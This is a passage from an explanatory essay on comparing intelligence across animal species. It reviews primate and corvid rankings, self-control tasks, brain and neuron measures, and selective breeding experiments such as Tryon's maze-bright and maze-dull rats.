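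Larger data sets may at least improve the evidence within each species. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) brings together 18 years of great ape research, which includes 262 experimental data sets according to Projeto GAP's *Great apes*. For mice, *A comprehensive and standardized pipeline for automated profiling of higher cognition* (2025) describes a cage that runs 11 learning tasks automatically. Automation reduces the influence of human handling, but the mice work for access to water, so differences in thirst could still make their scores correlate.

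## Comparisons between species

The general factors found within single species can't be used to rank a mouse against a crow. A more direct method is to give several species the same task and compare their scores, but an animal can fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. It may see the apparatus poorly, have no hands, care little about the reward or fear the experimenter. Monkeys and crows differ in all these ways, so any of them could explain why one species outscores the other.

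### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, called these factors *contextual variables* and argued that researchers can't remove them by treating two species alike. A day without food affects a rat and a goldfish differently, and it makes no sense to ask whether the two are equally hungry. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had suggested varying such factors systematically. If goldfish fail a task at every level of hunger, while rats pass at most levels, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. Few researchers have tried this, because they would have to repeat it for every other factor.

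One of Macphail's examples is how animals react when a reward shrinks. In 1942, Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets and then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed down and ran even more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. In 1967, Lowes and Bitterman cut the reward of trained goldfish from 40 worms to 4, and the fish swam as fast as before. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations about rewards, whereas fish learn only to respond to a stimulus.

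Bitterman's own later work undermined this conclusion. Goldfish learned to nose a target that showed, for example, either a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. They then learned which colour earned food, and after that which line did. They learned the lines faster when the rewarded line had originally appeared with the rewarded colour, so they must have linked the two stimuli, which Bitterman had thought fish couldn't do. Rats also don't always slow down below the comparison group's speed. In an alley, they don't do so when the reward is a sugar solution that becomes weaker.

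After reviewing many such cases, Macphail concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intellect, in kind or amount, among non-human vertebrates. He proposed that psychologists accept the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that no difference exists, until someone shows otherwise. He attributed humans' superior intellect to an inborn capacity for language.

In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), Macphail considered two other explanations for the lack of proven differences. Researchers might have exaggerated the importance of contextual variables, or each species might have learning mechanisms so specialised for its way of life that comparisons are meaningless. He found little support for either. Many animals can learn tasks unlike anything in their natural lives, which suggests they have some general ability to learn.

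Macphail's caution was justified, because psychologists had repeatedly denied abilities to species that later turned out to have them. But his standard is very hard to meet, because a species that has failed every version of a task so far might still pass another, and a single success would show that it has the ability. In 1984, for instance, Robert Epstein and colleagues reported that pigeons could push a box under a toy banana and climb up to peck it, much as chimpanzees had used boxes to reach fruit. The pigeons had first been trained separately to push boxes and to climb on them. If one species needs far more preparation than another, that may itself be a difference in intelligence.

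*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) agrees with Macphail that the evidence shows no differences in kind among non-human vertebrates, but argues that species differ in amount, mainly in how far researchers must adjust for contextual variables before an animal succeeds. This is more plausible than the strict null hypothesis that species don't differ in intelligence at all. However, humans design the tasks, so animals with eyes and hands like ours may need fewer adjustments for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

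### Two attempts to rank primates

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) tried to reduce the problem by comparing only primates, most of which see well and have fairly skilful hands, and by combining results from many tasks. A single factor such as poor eyesight might explain why lemurs do badly at one task, but it is unlikely to explain the same ranking on many unrelated tasks.

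Deaner and colleagues collected 30 test procedures from earlier studies, covering 24 genera (groups of closely related species) and nine kinds of task. The tasks included working food off a bent wire, remembering where someone had hidden food, and picking the odd one out of three objects. They compared only animals that had taken nearly identical tests, and they used the genera's rankings rather than their scores.

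Their statistical model treats a genus's performance in a test as the sum of three parts:

performance = general ability + special talent for that kind of task + error

They found no reliable sign of special talents. General ability alone correctly predicted 194 of the 229 comparisons between two genera, or 85 percent, and adding special talents to the model didn't improve its predictions. Great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) did significantly better than every other group. Prosimians, which include lemurs and galagos, tended to do worst. The model couldn't reliably separate the monkeys of Africa and Asia from those of the Americas.

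The 85 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because Deaner and colleagues estimated the abilities from the same comparisons they then predicted. They also left out procedures that showed no difference between genera and included no social tasks. Some samples were tiny, such as a memory test with only one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla.

Apes might also have done better because of their hands, since manual skill is strongly related to the overall ranking. Deaner and colleagues reply that many of the tasks only required uncovering a food well, which nearly all the animals could do. Differences appeared when the experimenter changed something else, such as how long the animal had to remember the right well. Eyesight can't easily explain the apes' lead over macaques either, because macaques see about as well as apes. These are good answers, but the ranking could still reflect several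 separate abilities that tended to evolve together, as Deaner and colleagues acknowledge.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared species using published reports instead of laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles for cases of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food such as nuts in shells. They added published counts of deception and corrected for the number of articles about each species, because scientists study chimpanzees far more than most monkeys.

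Across 62 species, correlations between the five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and the first principal component explained 65 percent of the variance. Species that scored higher on this component also tended to have larger brains and to do better in laboratory learning tests. Great apes, capuchins, macaques and baboons scored especially high. Capuchins live in the Americas and are only distantly related to the other three groups, so Reader and colleagues concluded that high intelligence had evolved at least four times.

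The method has its own biases. A chimpanzee cracking a nut is easier to notice than a monkey remembering which trees are in fruit, and observers who expect apes to be clever may report more clever behaviour. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96 percent of recorded tool use in primates. When an animal learned to use a tool by watching another, Reader and colleagues could count the report under both tool use and social learning, which may have raised the correlation between the two measures.

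The correlations in this study average about 0.6, far above the 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found between tasks within species. This study's correlations compare species, while Poirier and colleagues' compare individuals of the same species. Suppose two animals of one species score 20 and 30 on one task and 30 and 20 on another, while two animals of a second species score 80 and 90, then 90 and 80. Within each species, the animal that does better on one task does worse on the other. Yet the first species averages 25 on both tasks and the second averages 85, so the species averages are perfectly correlated. A general factor across species therefore doesn't require a general factor within any of them.

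### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014, Evan MacLean and many colleagues published a study of 567 animals from 36 species, most of them primates. They gave the animals two simple tasks with shared procedures rather than combining old studies.

In the *cylinder task*, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the opaque tube with a transparent one. The animal passes a trial if it goes round to an open end, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. In the *A-not-B task*, the experimenter repeatedly hides food under container A, then moves it to container B while the animal watches. The animal fails if it still searches A.

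MacLean's team considered both tasks to be tests of self-control. Great apes did best, and absolute brain size predicted a species' score better than brain size relative to body size did. If this held generally, researchers could estimate at least one part of intelligence from a simple physical measurement.

Only seven of the species were birds, and none belonged to *Corvus*, the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The ravens passed every trial, as MacLean's chimpanzees had, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large. The jackdaws averaged 97 percent, better than gorillas, whose brains are more than 90 times as large. Among the ten bird species tested so far, those with bigger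 brains tended to score better, but the relationship did not hold when birds and mammals were compared on the same scale.

Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, showed how much the apparatus affects performance. They gave eight pet cats ten trials on each of four transparent cylinders. The cats passed 98.75 percent of trials with a large glass cylinder, but only 73.75 percent with a small plastic one. The table combines some of these results with those of MacLean's and Kabadayi's teams.

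| Animal | Trials passed | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 |
| Cat (large glass cylinder) | 99% | about 30 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Dog | 79% | 87 |
| Cat (small plastic cylinder) | 74% | about 30 |

Cats therefore rank above gorillas or below dogs, depending on the cylinder. In follow-up experiments, the cats did better when the opening was wider and when the food was further from the transparent surface. They passed 47 percent of trials when the food was right against a long barrier and 99 percent when it was nine centimetres behind the same barrier. A cylinder of one size poses different problems for large and small animals, and nobody knows which size would make the task equally hard for both.

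Experience with transparent glass and plastic also affects performance. Kabadayi and colleagues found that four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning about transparent surfaces. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had been familiar with such surfaces since they were young. In *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* (2018), van Horik, Langley and colleagues raised pheasants under standard conditions and tested them with both a cylinder and a transparent barrier. Practice on either task improved later performance on the other, but individual birds did not perform consistently across the two.

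The A-not-B task has other problems. Each animal had only one test trial, with three containers, so an animal choosing at random would pass a third of the time. Searching the middle container counted as a failure of self-control, although the animal had never found food there and so had no habit to resist. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed MacLean's data and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. It presents this as support for the idea that only they have this kind of self-control. But Sarah Jelbert and colleagues found that New Caledonian crows did much better after training to follow a person's hand movements. The untrained crows may have had enough self-control but not watched the hand closely.

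Some critics doubt that either task measures self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected to MacLean's interpretation. Psychologists usually define self-control as giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later. An animal facing a cylinder has no smaller reward to give up and only has to hold back a useless movement, an ability Kabadayi and colleagues call *motor self-regulation*. According to *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, parrots are among the animals that can wait longest for a better reward. Yet they have done worse than crows and apes on the cylinder task.

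Scores on different tests of self-control should at least correlate with each other. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that they often don't. Scores on MacLean's two tasks correlated strongly across species, but Völter and colleagues found no correlation among individual animals in the same data. *The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control* compared dogs and wolves raised in the same way. The dogs did better on the cylinder task, while the wolves were quicker to find their way round a fence.

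The cylinder task is also too easy to distinguish between the best performers. Chimpanzees and ravens both scored 100 percent, so the task can't show whether one is better than the other. The swing-door task is harder and leaves more room for scores to differ. Food sits behind one of two doors, and pushing that door knocks the food out of reach, so the animal has to open the other one. Loyant and colleagues give the great apes' average as only 24 percent, and none of the three monkey species tested succeeded.

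### When the order depends on the task

Esther Herrmann and colleagues first reported on their 106 chimpanzees and 105 toddlers in 2007, together with 32 orangutans that took the same tests. Some tasks were physical, such as using a stick to reach something, and others were social, such as copying a solution. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of the physical tasks right, and orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about half as many.

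Herrmann's team concluded that people have special skills for learning from others, rather than simply being more intelligent than apes in general. The team argued that these skills appear early and later help people develop many other abilities. If toddlers had more of one general ability, they should also have done better on the physical tasks.

Other researchers, including the primatologist Christophe Boesch, objected that the tests favoured the children. Humans tested both groups, so the children dealt with their own species, often with a parent beside them, while the apes dealt with another species from inside an enclosure. This could have lowered the apes' social scores in particular. The ages also limit what the comparison can show, because the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average and nearly grown, while the children had barely begun to talk.

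*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports results for eight ravens on a version of the same battery. From four months old, the ravens did about as well as Herrmann's apes on most kinds of task, though worse on spatial ones. The battery is a better basis for comparing ravens with apes than the cylinder task, because it covers many skills and most scores were well below the maximum. But eight hand-raised birds may not represent ravens in general, and the experimenters had to adapt the tasks for animals with beaks.

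In a 2007 experiment, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. They briefly showed five numerals scattered across a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals beneath them. When the numerals appeared for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 percent right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80 percent right, but the students got only about 40 percent.

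Ayumu had practised for years, whereas the students had practised very little, but news reports presented the result as proof that chimpanzees have better memories than people. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising the task. In 2010, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two people they had trained did better than Ayumu.

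These later studies remove the evidence that chimpanzees are better at the task, but they don't show that the two species are equally good. Nobody matched the amount of practice between the species, and people have used numerals all their lives. Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence requires a novel task, so by their definition neither Ayumu's score nor the trained people's scores measure intelligence. Applying Chollet's definition would require knowing how fast each species improves from the same starting point. Ayumu may also have been exceptional, since his mother was less accurate on the same task at short exposures.

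Pigeons have an advantage on a task more like those in human intelligence tests. When people have to decide whether a shape matches a tilted copy or its mirror image, they take longer the more the copy is tilted. Valerie Hollard and Juan Delius found in 1982 that pigeons take about the same time at every angle. A bird looking down at the ground sees objects from all directions, so it may have little use for a notion of "upright". Weighting this task heavily enough would put pigeons above people, just as weighting mazes heavily put test-taker C above A.

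### Brain size and neuron counts

Behaviour is hard to compare across species, but measuring brains instead also presents two problems, according to Chappell (2016) in *Bird brains*. Scientists disagree about how to measure brain size, and they have no agreed way to compare the abilities that brain size should predict.

The simplest measure is brain mass. Another is the *encephalisation quotient* (EQ), the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the brain mass expected for its body mass. In a common version, the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 times the two-thirds power of the body mass in grams. For a person of 70 kilograms, this gives about 204 grams. If the person's brain has a mass of 1,500 grams, their EQ is about 7.

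Researchers can also estimate how many neurons a brain has. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues do this by breaking brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the neurons' nuclei in small samples. They often report separate figures for the *cerebral cortex*, the outer part of a mammal's brain, which carries out much of its perception, planning and reasoning. The equivalent region in birds is the *pallium*. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published neuron counts for parrots and crows in 2016. The EQs below are rough calculations from typical body weights.

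| Animal | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Person | 1,500 g | 7 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 2.2 | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.7 | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.1 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

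If intelligence were proportional to brain mass, an elephant would be about three times as intelligent as a person, and a raven far less intelligent than a macaque. All five elephants in MacLean's study failed the A-not-B task, despite having by far the largest brains, which counts against brain mass as a predictor of the scores. The result is weak evidence about elephants' intelligence, because the task depends on watching a hand and elephants rely heavily on smell and touch.

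EQ ranks humans first, but some of its other rankings don't match how animals perform on tests. By the same formula, a capuchin has an EQ of about 2.7 and a gorilla about 1.7. Yet gorillas ranked above capuchins in a large comparison of *reversal learning*, in which an animal must change its choice after the experimenter switches the rewarded object. Deaner and other colleagues returned to the primate rankings in 2007 and found that absolute brain size predicted them better than EQ did. Ravens have about the same EQ as an average mammal, which doesn't fit their results on the ape battery.

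Elephants also have far more neurons in total than people. About 98 percent of these neurons are in the *cerebellum*, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. This may be partly because the trunk needs such fine control.

Counting only neurons in the cortex or pallium gives the most believable ranking in the table. Humans come first. The count also helps explain how birds with such small brains can behave so flexibly, because their neurons are very densely packed. A macaw has slightly more of these neurons than a macaque, although its brain has only a quarter of the mass.

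Counting neurons in the cortex or pallium fails as a measure of intelligence for some species. One study estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as people. Cats have about 250 million, roughly half as many as dogs, but they outscored dogs on the cylinder task when the cylinder was large. The measure also doesn't apply to octopuses or bees, which have neither structure.

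Calling the whale's result a mistake assumes that people are more intelligent than pilot whales, an assumption based on behaviour. Researchers can therefore use neuron counts to support a ranking only if they already trust some behavioural tests. People came to trust thermometers over touch partly because physicists could explain why mercury expands. No comparable theory explains how many neurons a problem requires, or how the connections between neurons change that number.

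### Which rankings hold up

The best-supported ranking puts great apes above other primates. Deaner and colleagues found it using laboratory tests, and Reader and colleagues found it using mostly reports of natural behaviour. The two methods have different main biases, such as unsuitable apparatus in tests and observers' expectations in reports, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. Apes also led on most kinds of task, so they would still rank first under many different weightings of the tasks.

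The order below the great apes is much less certain. In Deaner's data, guenons, a group of African monkeys, came second of five genera at getting food off bent wires and last of six at picking the odd one out. Each result came from only two guenons, probably the same two. Macaques did better than capuchins on the bent wires but worse at picking the odd one out. In Reader's data, apes had a clearly higher average than other primates, but the averages for African and Asian monkeys, American monkeys and prosimians didn't differ significantly from one another. A particular genus, such as capuchins, may still stand out from its group.

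Deaner and colleagues began with ranks, so their results put apes ahead but can't show whether the gap between apes and macaques is larger than the gap between macaques and lemurs. Reader's scores depend on how often scientists reported certain kinds of behaviour. Although these scores look more like amounts than ranks do, a species with twice as many reports of tool use isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

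No comparable ranking exists across mammals, birds and fish. Macphail's strict null hypothesis now seems unlikely for primates, because to explain apes' better performance, contextual variables would have to favour them in very different tests and in the wild. His objection still largely holds for comparisons between a raven and a chimpanzee, or a goldfish and a rat. Researchers have found skills in which ravens match apes, but they have few tests that are hard enough for both and can be done equally well with a beak or a hand.

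## Breeding experiments that selected animals on one measure

Breeding experiments can show whether a measure tracks a general ability. A researcher chooses parents by their scores on one test for several generations, then checks what else has changed in their descendants. A maze test measures something general if rats bred to run that maze well are also better at other kinds of learning, and something narrower if they are better only at mazes.

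In 2023, someone on an online forum proposed breeding parrots for intelligence. Parrots talk, live a long time and are highly social, and the poster suggested vocabulary size as one crude, readily available metric. Another user outlined a programme with about 150 African greys and seven generations, and estimated that it would take 50 years. Psychologists have been trying to breed animals for intelligence since the 1920s, although one reply objected that nobody does this.

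### Heritability and the breeder's equation

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, within one population in one environment. It doesn't measure how much genes matter to the trait in general. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* illustrates this with scurvy. People get scurvy because their diet lacks vitamin C and because all humans have a broken version of a gene that lets most mammals make the vitamin. Since everyone has the broken gene, it can't explain why one person gets scurvy and another doesn't, so the heritability of scurvy is zero.

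Breeders mostly use a narrower version, written h², which counts only the genetic effects that add up in a simple way and therefore pass predictably from parents to offspring. The *breeder's equation* is

R = h² × S

where S is how far the chosen parents are above the population's average, and R is how far their offspring are above it.

Suppose that parrots in a flock know 50 words on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the birds differ) of 20. The breeder keeps the best fifth. If vocabulary follows a bell curve, these birds will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the flock's mean, which breeders call the *selection intensity*, or i. They know 78 words on average, so S is 28. If h² is 0.3, their chicks will average 50 + 0.3 × 28, or about 58 words. The other 20 words of the parents' lead came from things they don't reliably pass on, such as a talkative owner.

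The gain is 1.4 × 0.3, or 0.42 standard deviations per generation. Over seven generations this adds up to 2.9 standard deviations. The average bird would then know about 109 words, a larger vocabulary than 99 percent of the original flock had.

### Correlated response

The forum proposal was for intelligent parrots, not just talkative ones. How much another trait changes when a breeder selects on vocabulary depends on the *genetic correlation* between the two, written r_G, which is the degree to which the same inherited differences affect both. The change in the other trait is the *correlated response*. Measured in standard deviations of that trait, it is

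correlated response = i × h_X × h_Y × r_G

where X is the trait under selection, Y is the other trait, and h is the square root of heritability.

With a heritability of 0.3, its square root, h, is about 0.55. If the parents chosen are 1.4 standard deviations above average in vocabulary, their *genes* for vocabulary will be 1.4 × 0.55, or 0.77, standard deviations above average. If the genetic correlation is 0.2, their genes for problem-solving will be only 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.15, standard deviations above average. Genes account for only part of the differences in problem-solving, so multiplying by 0.55 again gives the expected gain in performance, 0.08 standard deviations.

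| Genetic correlation with vocabulary | Gain in problem-solving per generation | Gain after seven generations | Share of the original flock that the average bird would then beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 2.4 | 99% |

The same programme could therefore produce birds that talk far more but are only slightly better at solving problems, or birds that are exceptional at both. Vocabulary would rise equally fast in both cases, so a breeder who measured only vocabulary couldn't tell which was happening. Even the larger gain in problem-solving would be relative to other parrots and wouldn't show how the birds compare with chimpanzees.

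Selecting on a proxy can work better than selecting on the trait itself. Suppose problem-solving tests are so unreliable in parrots that their scores have a heritability of only 0.1, while vocabulary has a heritability of 0.3. Selecting on vocabulary would then improve problem-solving faster than selecting on problem-solving scores if the genetic correlation between the two traits were above 0.58.

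### The assumptions behind the parrot figures

These inputs are all assumptions, since nobody has measured the heritability of vocabulary in parrots or its genetic correlation with problem-solving. Heritability estimates for learning in other animals vary widely. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* cites 0.08 for fruit flies, between 0.39 and 0.54 for honeybees, and 0.00 for learning to tell two cues apart in red junglefowl. With a heritability of 0.08, vocabulary would rise by only 0.8 standard deviations in seven generations.

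The breeder's equation also leaves out genes that help only in certain combinations, which parents tend to break up when they reproduce. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* cites crosses between lines of fruit flies bred for learning, which suggested that such combinations matter a good deal. A small flock would also lose genetic variation, even without selection. With thirty parents per generation, it would lose about a sixtieth of that variation each generation, or 11 percent over seven.

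The genetic correlation may also fall as selection goes on, for several reasons:

- Genes with a large effect on vocabulary spread fastest. Once every bird has them, they no longer cause differences between birds. If they were the genes that also helped with problem-solving, the remaining variation in vocabulary would come mostly from genes for things like mimicry.
- Some of the correlation may come from past mating rather than shared genes. Tryon (1942), in *Individual Differences*, pointed out that if animals that are good at one thing tend to mate with animals that are good at another, their descendants will inherit both sets of genes together. Once mating no longer follows this pattern, the two sets gradually separate.
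- Keeping only the most talkative birds narrows the range of vocabulary, which weakens its correlation with everything else. With the inputs above, this would lower a genetic correlation of 0.8 to about 0.78 in the first generation of chicks.

### The common pathway condition

A breeder's choice of test would matter less if every test of intelligence reflected one underlying trait, as in what twin researchers call the *common pathway* model. In this model, genes and upbringing can improve performance on several tests at once only by improving the underlying trait, although each test also has influences of its own. Breeding from animals that score well on any one test would then raise the trait in their offspring, and with it their scores on all the other tests.

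For example, suppose the trait has a heritability of 0.5 and a breeder selects on a test that correlates with it at 0.7. Breeding only from the top-scoring fifth raises the trait by 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.49 standard deviations, in a generation. Selecting on a test with a weaker correlation would also raise the trait, but more slowly. Scores on another test that correlates with the trait at 0.8 should rise by 0.39 standard deviations, and scores on one that correlates at 0.4 should rise by 0.20.

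In the alternative, the *independent pathway* model, genes and upbringing affect each test score directly. Two tests might correlate mainly because a good home helps with both, in which case breeding for high scores on one would leave scores on the other almost unchanged. An ordinary correlation between test scores therefore can't show how selecting for one would affect the other.

Twin studies can check this in people. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose one twin's vocabulary correlates with the other twin's reasoning at 0.5 in identical pairs and at 0.3 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives 0.4, the part of the correlation that comes from shared genes. If each test has a heritability of 0.5, the genetic correlation is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

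Human IQ data fit the common pathway model fairly well. In 2014, Matthew Panizzon and colleagues compared several models using test scores from middle-aged American male twins. The best model had *g* at the top and narrower abilities below it. *g* had a heritability of 86 percent and accounted for most, but not all, of the genetic influence on the narrower abilities. In 2021, Javier de la Fuente and colleagues used DNA from British volunteers who had taken seven cognitive tests. On average, a single genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variance in a test, but the share differed greatly between tests.

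By these figures, selection on one test would raise *g*, but much of the genetic gain would go into whatever that test measures apart from *g*. Tryon's point about mating also applies to people, who tend to marry others with a similar education, so some of the genetic correlation may not reflect shared genes. A result from people also doesn't show that rats or parrots meet the same condition.

### Tryon's maze-bright and maze-dull rats

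Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, started with 142 rats from mixed laboratory stock. Each rat ran a maze with 17 blind alleys once a day for 19 days to reach food, and its score was the total number of blind alleys it entered. In an earlier sample of 141 rats, Tryon had estimated the reliability of this measure at 0.99 out of 1. He mated the rats that entered the fewest blind alleys with each other, did the same with those that entered the most, and repeated this in each generation.

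According to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, the two lines had almost completely separated after seven generations. The breeder's equation makes that speed plausible. With the inputs assumed for the parrots, selecting in both directions would put two lines 5.9 standard deviations apart in seven generations, leaving almost no overlap. Further selection did not widen the gap in Tryon's rats.

Tryon's other results already suggested that the bright rats would not be brighter at everything. When ordinary rats ran a second maze of the same general type, their errors on the two mazes correlated at 0.77. But other researchers found that maze errors had correlations of about zero with the time a rat took to open a puzzle-box and with learning to choose a lit or a dark path. All of these measures were reliable, so noise can't explain the near-zero correlations. Tryon concluded that rats have many learning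 abilities and no general one.

Tryon also tried to find out what the maze ability consisted of. Once rats had learned the maze, he turned off the lights, removed part of the route, swapped sections and covered the maze with a blanket to disrupt sounds. The same rats remained the best, so eyesight and memorised chains of movements couldn't explain their lead. He thought the good rats had a better grasp of direction and distance.

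In 1949 the psychologist L. V. Searle tested rats from both lines on about thirty measures of learning, motivation and emotion. The bright rats were better in the original maze but in only some of the others, and the dull rats did as well or better on several measures. The bright rats were strongly motivated by food and less motivated to escape from water. The dull rats cared less about food and seemed afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Tryon's maze had many such parts. Searle found no evidence that the lines differed in learning ability itself.

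The bright and dull rats also differed in the cues they used. The psychologist I. Krechevsky put 23 bright and 23 dull rats in a box with a lit path and a dark one, and changed the right answer unpredictably so that the rats could not solve the problem. Most of the time, the bright rats kept choosing the same side, while the dull rats kept choosing the lit path or kept choosing the dark one. The dull rats might therefore do better when the right answer depends on what they see.

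Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, tested about 100 descendants of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines of rats. The dull rats were consistently better at learning which of two visual cues was correct, and at relearning after the cues switched, whether they were working for food or to avoid shocks. When they worked for food on the switching task, the worst dull rat beat the best bright one. Markowitz and Becker concluded that the labels "bright" and "dull" were clearly faulty.

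These findings strongly support the view that the maze measured a narrow trait. If it had measured a general ability, the bright line should have improved on other learning tasks too, in proportion to how well each reflected that ability, and shouldn't have ended up far behind on one of them. But the findings don't prove that genes for maze-running harm visual learning. Tryon bred only one line in each direction, and in a small closed line, genes unrelated to the maze can spread or disappear by chance. Tryon's lines differed in hunger, but W. T. Heron's separate bright and dull lines, also selected on a maze, did not, so selection on the same kind of test had apparently produced good maze-runners with different temperaments.

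Wahlsten (1972) complained in a review that psychologists' genetic methods had become more sophisticated while their measures of learning had not, and that many studies seemed to measure learning simply because it was convenient. Researchers can use a single maze to show that breeding changes behaviour, but they need a varied set of tests to find out what changed.

### Rearing and handlers' expectations

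A difference between two lines can also depend on how the animals grow up. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, used bright and dull rats from lines bred at McGill University in Montreal, not Tryon's. They raised some in very bare cages and others in cages full of objects to explore, and compared them with rats raised in ordinary laboratory cages. The average numbers of errors on a series of maze problems were:

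| Rearing | Bright line | Dull line |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cages | 170 | 170 |
| Ordinary cages | 117 | 164 |
| Cages full of objects | 111 | 120 |

The lines differed clearly only when they grew up in ordinary cages. The dull rats improved greatly in an interesting environment, and the bright ones got much worse in a bare one. Fuller (1960), in *Behavior Genetics*, suggested that both lines had the same upper limit but the dull rats needed more stimulation to reach it. The problems may also have been too easy to distinguish the two lines when both grew up in the interesting environment, just as the cylinder task was too easy to distinguish chimpanzees from ravens.

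A gain that breeders measure in one environment may not appear in another, because heritability is specific to a population and its environment. A parrot breeder who bought birds from many different homes would also find it hard to tell whether a large vocabulary came from the bird's own ability or its owner's teaching.

The handlers can affect scores too. In 1963, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 students five rats each. They told half the students that their rats came from a maze-bright line and the rest that theirs came from a maze-dull one, but they had assigned the rats at random. The "bright" rats made about 2.3 correct choices in ten trials a day, and the "dull" ones made about 1.5.

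Some readers took this to mean that Tryon's lines might differ only because he expected them to, but *Tryon's Rat Experiment* gives good reasons to reject that idea. Tryon used automatic equipment to run the rats and record their errors, so nobody handled them during a test. The differences between his lines were also far larger than those between the students' rats, and they grew over generations, though there is no obvious reason why an expectation effect would grow. Rosenthal and Fode's results were barely significant, even with a lenient statistical test. Expectations are a more serious worry when owners count their own parrots' words, or when experimenters have to interact with an animal knowing which line it comes from.

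### Flies, wasps and mice bred for learning

Insects breed quickly, so researchers can keep several separate lines and check whether the same changes appear in each. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies by where they laid their eggs. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of them bitter. Later they offered both flavours without the bitter taste and bred from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour between generations so flies couldn't succeed through an inborn preference for one fruit. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* reports marked differences in learning and memory over 15 generations.

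In 2007, Mery, Kawecki and two colleagues tested whether the improvement extended to a different task. Flies smelled an odour while being shaken, then chose between that odour and another in a small maze. Seven selected lines avoided the odour paired with shaking better than five unselected lines. They learned faster and had better long-term memory.

Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest support for an ability broader than the test used for selection. Selection had not involved shaking, and seven lines of flies are unlikely to have improved together by chance. But both tasks required a fly to remember a smell or taste that came with something unpleasant, so the result supports a general ability to learn such associations, which is much narrower than what people mean by intelligence.

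Other selection experiments on learning had mixed results. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment in which researchers let female parasitic wasps lay eggs on a yellow or a blue background, and bred only from those that chose the same colour a day later. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations. But *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* (2025) reports that fruit flies selected for their performance in an odour maze changed in how they climbed, not in how they learned. A maze score can depend on how an animal moves, so selecting for a high score may improve movement without changing learning.

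Better learning can also bring disadvantages. *The quick are the dead* notes that flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae, while flies bred for better long-term memory coped worse with drying out. *What are the costs of learning?* found no loss of lifespan or fertility in the wasps, but their learning gradually fell back towards its original level after selection stopped, which suggests that learning well had some small disadvantage. *Selection of Mice for Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution* warns that mice bred for understanding that a hidden object still exists might lose this gain in later generations even if selection continues, as happened in an earlier experiment with a different reasoning task.

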